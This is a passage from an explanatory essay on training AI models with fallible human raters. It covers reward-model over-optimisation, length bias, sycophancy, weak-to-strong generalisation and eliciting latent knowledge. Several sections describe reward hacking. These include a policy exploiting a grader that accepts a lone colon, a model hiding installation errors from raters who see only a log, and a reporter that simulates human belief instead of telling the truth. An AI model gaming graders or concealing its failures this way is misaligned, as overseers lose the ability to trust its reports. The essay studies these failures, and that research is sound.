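| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The three datasets differ sharply in the last row, where agreement is an error. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users, who often judge replies to their own questions. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the rater's role explains part of the difference. The datasets also contain different questions and models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that role. Still, it gives some support to Schulman's worry about letting the person who wrote a prompt rate the reply.

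This weakens the claim that people simply prefer to hear that they are right. But training could produce sycophancy even if the ratings are sound. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree with users in general. Adding more cases in which the user is wrong might solve that problem, but better raters wouldn't.

### Pooling the ratings

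Developers can ask several people to judge the same answer and take the majority verdict, which reduces occasional mistakes but makes the verdict more likely to be wrong on questions that most raters get wrong. If each rater independently has a 20 per cent chance of getting a question wrong, the majority verdict of five raters will be wrong 6 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent, the majority verdict will be wrong 68 per cent of the time with five raters and 85 per cent of the time with twenty-five.

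AI-drafted medical notes provide a small example of both errors that a majority vote of raters would catch and errors it might miss. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted the false detail, and only the least experienced left it in, so a majority vote would have caught it. Six drafts also omitted information. When the physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, they omitted the same item 21 times out of 36, so a vote among them might well have missed it. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't very important. But *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

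McAleese and colleagues looked at answers in ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated flawless. A second contractor working alone gave a substantially lower rating only 6 per cent of the time. When CriticGPT flagged a problem and contractors could read its criticism, they lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and the model sometimes flags bugs that don't exist. They still suggest that two contractors often miss the same faults.

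Majority voting can even discard a correct verdict. Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four judgments of each output. Under that rule, one crowdworker who looks up a fact and finds it wrong is outvoted by three who didn't look it up. On matters of taste, there may be no stable majority. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing, points out that when annotators agree hardly more often than they would by chance, the winner depends on which annotators took part.

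Raters' preferences for length, enthusiasm and agreement appear in averages over thousands of votes, so averaging has not removed them. They also don't come from a few eccentric voters, since people who made fewer than 20 comparisons each supplied 95 per cent of the comparisons on Scale AI's site. These preferences are mostly too weak to make a false answer beat a true one on their own, but they are strong enough to reward a model for padding a true answer.

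## Flaws of the reward model and flaws of the human judge

The policy is trained on scores from a reward model, which predicts raters' preferences and makes mistakes of its own. An answer may score well because the reward model has a flaw that any person would notice, or because it correctly predicts the approval of people who are mistaken. Improving the reward model fixes only the first problem. That problem is also fairly easy to find, since a developer who reads a few outputs will see that something has gone wrong. Raters' mistakes are harder to find because the score rises and people like the results, so training seems to be working.

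### Finding where the approval disappears

A developer can tell the reward model's artefacts from the human raters' blind spots by having two groups judge high-scoring answers. The first group is fresh raters, who get the same instructions and time limit as the original raters but supplied none of the training data. If they reject an answer, its high score was an artefact. Experts with no time limit then look for blind spots by checking the answers that the fresh raters approved.

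| Reward model | Fresh raters | Untimed experts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | Reject | Reject | Reward-model artefact |
| High score | Approve | Reject | Blind spot |
| High score | Approve | Approve | Good answer, or an error that experts share |

The first three columns correspond to Wen and colleagues' R^train, R^human and R*. Suppose fresh raters approve 80 out of 100 high-scoring answers and experts confirm only 55 of those 80. Then about 20 answers owed their scores to artefacts of the reward model and about 25 to the raters' blind spots. But raters also approve some wrong answers before any reinforcement learning, so the developer has to run the same test on the starting model. Only a rise in wrongly approved answers suggests that the model learned to exploit the raters during training.

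*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project whose raters gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Those raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source. For the new project, the researchers gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). This remedy worked because the researchers could see what the raters were getting wrong, so it wouldn't help with a mistake that the researchers also made.

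### The inverted U

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effects of over-optimisation, which means training a policy too hard against a reward model. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different weight on the drift penalty, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. With a little optimisation, raters liked the summaries more. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the reward model predicted further improvement, but raters' approval levelled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

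The over-optimised summaries were bizarre. The policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Many others contained triple question marks, complained about somebody's "policy" and ended with "pls halp". Raters immediately rejected such summaries, so they were clearly an artefact of the reward model.

Moderate optimisation worked well. Raters preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters over human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But raters supplied both the training data and the verdicts, so the curve shows where their approval started to fall, and the true quality of the summaries could have peaked earlier.

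### Formulas for over-optimisation

Accurate curves need far more human judgments than researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the policies' gold scores.

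They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

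Here α reflects how much the policy really improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, R in best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a distance of 2 corresponds to about 147 answers.

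| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and searching through 60,000 gives a worse result than searching through ten. In reinforcement learning, the policy's score from the gold model peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

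One of the test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 instead of 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 instead of 0.48). With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

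Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training proxies on more comparisons also reduced over-optimisation, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, didn't exploit the proxy more than the one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance. This seems to count against Cotra's view that exploitation gets worse as models become more capable, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also thought that neither policy could deliberately manipulate a grader, and warned that the formulas might fail for policies that could.

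Because the gold judge was a model, these curves measure artefacts but not blind spots. The 6-billion-parameter model had learned from human comparisons, so it presumably had some of the raters' biases, and any gain a policy made by exploiting one of them would have counted as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. New raters watching from the same angle would presumably have approved of that too.

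Later work has extended the curves without removing this limitation. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them, with GPT-4 as the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable gold score grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best possible gain by about 41 per cent.

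The same trend held when Aouad and colleagues reversed a third of the labels. But they chose those labels at random, and a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the verdicts, so the result doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong in a consistent direction.

### How a preference for length grows

A reward model can exaggerate a real human preference, such as the preference for longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, they grouped answers by length and compared rewards within each group. They also repeated the training with a reward based only on length, which was highest for answers near a target length, in place of the reward model. The win rates in the table are against the starting model.

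| Dataset | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain unrelated to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human comparisons) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (automatically generated preferences) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length did about as well as a learned reward model on all three datasets. The win rates came from language models imitating human judges, and these models may themselves favour long answers. That bias can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training.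 The researchers suspect that the drift penalty prevented the policy from adding repetitive filler, so it had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

The comparisons in all three datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores depended much more on length. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced that dataset so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 per cent to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides length. Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, but no remedy worked on every dataset.

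Stiennon and colleagues had already measured the difference between people and a reward model. They had raters make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. A policy that pads its answers may therefore be exploiting flaws in both the reward model and the human judges, in which case new raters would approve some of the padding and object to the rest.

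### AI graders that accept empty answers

The language models that now do much of the grading have artefacts too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty replies on a range of models. GPT-4o wrongly marked replies containing only punctuation, such as a single colon, as correct at rates of up to 35 per cent. Two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, did the same for the words "Thought process:", with nothing after them, at rates as high as 60 to 90 per cent.

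A policy could easily learn to exploit this. If it solves a hard problem 20 per cent of the time and the grader accepts a lone colon 35 per cent of the time, the colon earns more reward. Training would reinforce the empty reply whenever it happened to occur and score well, even if the policy had no information about the grader. The researchers trained their own graders, which resisted these replies very well. All the models they tested are now old. A developer would probably notice a policy that answered everything with a colon, but would find it harder to notice that a grader was accepting plausible but faulty proofs.

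### What the usual repairs can fix

One common repair is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest. This works on artefacts that differ between the models. If three of them score a page of repeated phrases at 5, 0 and −1, using the lowest score removes the incentive to write it. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. An ensemble does not correct a blind spot in the raters, because all its models learn from the same raters.

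The drift penalty has a similar limit. Stiennon and colleagues used it partly to keep the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. A policy that had moved a given distance from its starting point got the same gold score with or without the penalty, though the researchers thought this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

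Stopping early helps when the errors are far from the starting model, but many blind spots are close to it. If the starting model already writes a fluent wrong answer half the time, writing it every time requires a KL divergence of only 0.69 on that question. In the invented example above, the gold score kept rising until the divergence reached 4. A penalty strong enough to keep the model from always giving the wrong answer would also prevent most of the useful improvement.

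Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Retraining helps because raters see the strange outputs and reject them. When the new answers exploit the raters' own blind spots, though, raters approve them, and retraining reinforces the reward model's mistake.

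### When a flawed score can be exploited at all

These repairs are partial, so it would be useful to know whether some flawed scores are safe to optimise without limit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. Otherwise it is hackable, meaning that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

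They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it's hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one, though it can score two sets equally when the owner prefers one, or differently when the owner values them equally.

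The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but they're worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Limiting the choice to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. But for a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist.

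Language models sample their words at random, so in practice every reward model is hackable, whether its errors are artefacts or blind spots. The researchers call their own definition arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that training would never find, and the theorem doesn't quantify how much true reward that policy would lose.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The researchers built small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, paired a random true reward with proxies at various distances from it, and optimised the proxies increasingly strongly. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.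 This figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward points in some direction through it. If the true goal lies east and slightly south, and the proxy points east and slightly north, walking in the proxy's direction also makes progress towards the true goal until the walker reaches the shape's eastern wall. The only way to increase the proxy further is to walk north along the wall, away from the goal. This is less likely to happen when the angle between the two directions is smaller.

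Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop training. If the developer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, training can stop as soon as the proxy's rate of increase falls below a threshold that depends on that angle. The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in their experiments, but it stopped training so early that it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the world. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall. A developer could estimate the angle using expert judgments, but can't use ordinary ratings to work out how far those ratings are from the truth.

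### Errors that slow training, do nothing or help

Not every error in the reward affects the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on training. They analyse a simplified policy answering a single prompt, where the pressure to write a particular answer more often is

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

An error is harmful if it gives a bad answer a higher score than the best one. It can also be harmful if it gives a common bad answer a middling score, because the policy may get stuck on that answer. Errors are usually benign if the misscored answer still scores below the starting policy's average, or if the policy almost never writes it. An error can be beneficial if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that would otherwise attract the policy.

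Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 30 per cent, and all the others are worth −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the pressure towards the mediocre answer is 0.372 and the pressure towards the best one is 0.0144. At first, training favours the mediocre answer about 26 times as strongly. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough, and that wrongly giving the mediocre answer the lowest score prevents this delay.

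They used these ideas to improve the standard measure of a reward model's quality, which is how often it ranks answers correctly. Their version ignores errors that are probably benign. It was usually better at predicting which of 13 reward models would produce the best policy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Here too, the correct rankings were defined by another reward model, so the results don't show how well either measure predicts an expert's verdict.

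The classification helps explain why a blind spot can do damage early in training, while some artefacts appear only late. The starting model often already writes fluent wrong answers, and raters score them above average, so training pushes the model strongly towards them from the beginning. The starting model would hardly ever end a summary with "pls halp". An error in scoring such a rare phrase has little effect at first, but the longer training continues, the rarer the phrase has to be for Shang and colleagues' guarantee to hold.

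## Whether training on fallible labels yields a truthful model or a model of the labeller

If raters are right about 95 answers in 100, a model could match most of their verdicts by learning what is true, or all of them by learning to predict what raters will conclude. These two solutions give the same answers wherever the raters are right, so most of the training data can't distinguish them. They give different answers on questions that raters cannot judge.

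### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video people would like. Some plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the system couldn't predict such a video correctly unless it represented the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a way to ask it what happened. They would add a component called the reporter, which reads the system's internal state, and train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.

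They hope to get a reporter that they call the direct translator, which puts the system's own representation of the situation into human terms. If the system records what is at each position in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond in a robber's bag and answers that it is gone. They fear getting a human simulator instead, which answers with whatever a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If the fake would fool the person, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

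Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't. Even with perfect labels, the translator scores only as well as the simulator, so the result depends on which one the training method tends to find. Christiano and colleagues mostly study the case of perfect labels, because they think developers could probably reduce or tolerate errors in the data, whereas a training method that tends to find the wrong reporter might be much harder to fix.

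Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. Developers could have one person secretly tamper with the vault and label the result, so that a reporter simulating an ordinary onlooker would contradict the label. But a reporter could instead simulate an onlooker who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would fit the new labels and still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. Cotra's chain of increasingly well-informed raters has the same limit.

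### What fifty mistakes are worth

Counting bits gives a rough idea of how many mistakes it takes to favour the simulator. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. On this approach, the best explanation of a set of labels is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe, including the bits needed to record the labels given its predictions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are systematically wrong, and both solutions assume a noise rate of 5 per cent. Then

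cost of a label the solution predicts = −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.07 bits

cost of a label it gets wrong = −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.32 bits

Each label that a solution mispredicts takes about 4.25 extra bits to encode. The truthful solution mispredicts all 50 wrong labels, which adds about 212 bits, so the rater-predicting solution has the shorter total if its description is less than 212 bits longer. That is only enough to store about 27 characters of plain text. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the margin grows to about 21,000 bits, while the description of how raters think stays the same length. More labels of the same kind therefore favor the rater-predicting solution.

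This works only if the errors follow a pattern. If they are random, the solution has to list them, and specifying which 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 282 bits, more than it saves.

The example leaves out solutions between the two extremes. If all 50 errors come from one misconception, a model can tell the truth in general and learn a short exception for that topic. This would do much less harm than a general habit of predicting raters, and it may also take fewer bits. The 5 per cent noise rate is also an assumption. At an assumed rate of one wrong label in 10,000, each misfit would take 13.3 bits to encode and the allowance would rise to about 660 bits.

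Description length also depends on what the model has already learned. Pretraining may have given it good representations of both the facts and people's opinions about them, so either solution might need only a few extra bits. Neural networks also don't minimise description length exactly. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites one experiment in which large networks fitted completely arbitrary labels, and another in which networks could still generalise when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones, though they needed more data.

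If a training method had a built-in preference for honesty, a few labelling errors wouldn't overcome it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method needing only 10,000 labels to learn the honest reporter could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. To make errors that rare, developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, have an AI critic point out how a person might be mistaken, and recheck labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. These measures would help most with careless errors, because people are often confident in the mistakes their blind spots cause.

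### Which solution is simpler

There is good reason to expect a direct translator to be simpler than a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason from what they see, including how their beliefs fit together, while the translator only has to find each human concept in the system's internal state. The translator may also need less computation, because it can look up what the system has already inferred. If so, an ordinary penalty on complexity or running time might be enough to produce an honest reporter.

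Christiano and colleagues answer with a counterexample. The human simulator is only as complicated as human reasoning, but the translator becomes more complicated as the system's concepts move further from human ones. If a system represented a room as atoms or physical fields, the translator would need a long series of definitions to work out how many people were in it. They see no obvious limit to how complicated the translator could become, so for a sufficiently alien system, simulating a person could be simpler. The system may also have already learned a good model of people, which the reporter could easily reuse.

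The counterexample shows that simplicity doesn't guarantee honesty, which is enough to rule it out for Christiano and colleagues, who wanted a method that works in the worst case. It is little evidence of how often training produces a simulator. Language models learn mainly from human writing, so their concepts may be fairly close to ours, which should make translation easier. But the same writing is full of information about what people believe, which may make simulation easier too.

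Developers could also look for patterns in the reporter's answers that only a simulator would produce. Suppose that after some unusual action there is a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault really protects the diamond, so the video looks fine about half the time. A person who sees a good video but doesn't understand the action might think tampering and protection equally likely to explain it. A simulator of that person would report each about 25 per cent of the time but hardly ever both together, whereas independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. Developers could penalise this pattern, but a more elaborate simulator could learn to avoid it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the original work, describes a similar problem with a proposal to reward reporters for more variable answers.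 The simulator could use the system's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that a person would find believable.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the pessimistic case as theorems. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent, roughly one that does as well as possible by the evaluator's standard, is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The first result follows almost directly from its premise, because a truthful agent cannot score perfectly against labels that contain errors. How much it matters for real models depends on how closely they fit the labels, which experiments can measure.

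### Whether students copy their supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small AI models at OpenAI as stand-ins for fallible people. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much more capable model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally, they trained the more capable model on correct labels to find its ceiling, and calculated

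performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling model's. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent and the ceiling model 74.9 per cent, so the student recovered 42 per cent of the gap.

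| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps |
| Predicting human preferences for ChatGPT's answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, so they weren't only imitating them. But they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means they had copied some of the errors. When the student was far more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it had finished one pass through the data. The weakest result was on ChatGPT preferences, the task closest to RLHF.

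Larger students copied fewer of the errors, which is evidence against the idea that more capable models always exploit their supervisors more. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's mistakes may be hard for another to fit when data are limited. They warn that human mistakes could be easier to copy, since future models will probably have clear representations of how people behave.

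"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether a student model would imitate its supervisor when imitation was trivial. Every question included the supervisor's verdict, worded as "I think this is" correct or incorrect, and then asked what the student thought. The student's average recovery of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Users who state an opinion in their question make their verdict similarly easy to predict.

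The pattern of the errors mattered as much as their number. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues gave students two equally accurate sets of labels. Students did little better than the supervisor when they could simulate it perfectly, but much better when the errors were random. In another test, the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, and students learned these errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

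Changing the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, reduced the copying. For the largest student and the weakest supervisor, this raised the share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The method relies on the student's initial predictions being right, and it gave little protection when the question included the supervisor's verdict, where the average was 4.6 per cent.

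Later theory helps explain these results. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression, which is much simpler, and finds that the student filters out much of the teacher's random noise but inherits the teacher's error in whatever it learns from the teacher. What the teacher can't represent limits the student's performance. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows, again for a simple kind of student, that deciding how much to trust each supervisor based on the supervisors' own errors can work badly, because students filter out some errors and absorb others. A developer who hires the most accurate raters may therefore not get the most accurate model.

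### Models trained on wrong answers

Already knowing the truth doesn't stop a model from learning false answers. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, researchers trained Llama models on a mixture of true and false facts. The 8-billion-parameter model had probably learned many of the facts in pretraining. Its accuracy didn't improve, but it gave the planted false answers far more often.

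*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less competent and less safe after training on data in which only 10 per cent of the answers were wrong. A student model trained by Burns and colleagues was more accurate than its supervisor, which was wrong 43 per cent of the time. These results are compatible because the first compares a model with itself before the training, while the second compares a model with its labels. A model can easily be more accurate than its labels and still be worse than it was before, and a developer who only checks whether it is more accurate than its raters would miss the lost accuracy.

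The decline in safety suggests that models may learn something from wrong answers beyond the answers themselves. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trains models to state false outcomes of events as fact, with true outcomes as a control, and also reports that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. Raters who reward statements the model recognises as false might have a similar effect, though much less consistently than a set of deliberately false answers.

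Researchers invented the errors in those experiments. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied real errors by annotators on DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform for medical and scientific data. The rarity of an event biased individual judgments in a predictable way, and the bias remained after the judgments were pooled. Neural networks trained on labels corrected for this bias gave more accurate probabilities and were better at detecting rare events. The correction worked because the researchers knew which bias to look for and had correct answers to measure it against.

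### What a model knows when it answers wrongly

A model that has learned to give a rater's wrong answers may still represent the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he approves 23 + 45 = 78. They trained 96 of these models, eight on each of 12 datasets.

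They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether Alice would call a statement true. A probe that did well on Alice's questions might have found either the truth or whatever the model was about to answer. Bob's questions separate these possibilities. The researchers measured how reliably each probe scored true statements above false ones. On this measure, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and still recovered 75 per cent when probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. A separate detector, which had seen only normal activity on Alice's easy questions, also distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's very well.

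So a limited direct translator was available inside models that gave Bob's answers. But the training had also rewarded correct answers for Alice, which favoured keeping the truth easily accessible. A model trained only on Bob's labels might not keep the truth as accessible. Probes that used no labels did much worse when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the data at once, recovering only 15 to 36 per cent on Bob's hard questions.

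A different label-free approach has done better than human labels on at least one task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels that were only 60 per cent accurate. A method that used no human labels reached 80 per cent, the same as training on correct labels. The method failed when the researchers secretly defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) raises another problem, which is that some other feature of the data may be more prominent to the model than truth. That feature could be what a typical person would believe, in which case the method might find a human simulator even without human labels.

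### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can mislead a model even when they reason sensibly, if they can't see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only some of the evidence, such as a log file. They form a belief about what happened and prefer the run they think was better. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as if the raters had seen everything, so with unlimited data it learns to reward how good a run looks to them.

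Let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value that raters infer from what they see. Then

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes raters overestimate it more on average and gets a higher score from them. It shows *overjustification* if, by the same comparison, it makes raters underestimate it less but achieves less true value, meaning that it gives up too much value to prove that it did good work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

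In their example, a model installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program. Success is worth 11, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and stopping after the driver is worth 1. The model can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the user minds the concealment. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the model stopped or hid a failure. A rater who thinks a failure was hidden with probability p values the run at 1 − p(5 + r), and prefers it to a logged failure whenever p is less than 5/(5 + r).

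Suppose r = 5, which makes the threshold one half, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is only 20 per cent likely. If the second installation succeeds half the time, the averages are as follows.

| Policy | True value | Value the rater infers |
|---|---|---|
| Install and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide any errors | 1 | 5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, a failure called deceptive inflation. Making the rater more suspicious removes this incentive but can create another. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, so that stopping is best, and the rater now thinks a hidden failure is 90 per cent likely. Stopping is still worth 1, but the rater values it at −8. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. This is overjustification, in which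 the model makes an attempt it should have skipped so that it doesn't appear to have hidden a failure.

The theorem generalises this result. Suppose that what raters see is fully determined by what happened, and that a policy that is best according to their feedback isn't truly best. Compared with any truly best policy that the feedback ranks lower, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The model doesn't need any concept of a rater, because the learned reward is already higher when errors are hidden. But the theorem describes only the policy with the highest reward, which training may not find. In a small simulation with an artificial rater, the switch from hiding errors to logging them came exactly where Lang and colleagues had calculated.

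If developers knew what raters believed when they saw each log, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. The correction can't always work, because some facts never affect what raters see. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the model suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn from any number of ratings how much the user minds the suppression when the installation succeeds.

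## Whether gradient descent finds the policy with the highest reward

Lang and colleagues' theorem describes the policy that scores best with fallible raters, and Cotra's argument compares the rewards for honesty and exploitation. Neither establishes whether training finds the policy with the highest reward. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes a long series of small changes to a network's internal numbers, each in the direction that improves the score fastest from their current values. It does not compare every possible policy and choose the one with the highest reward.

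### What one update does

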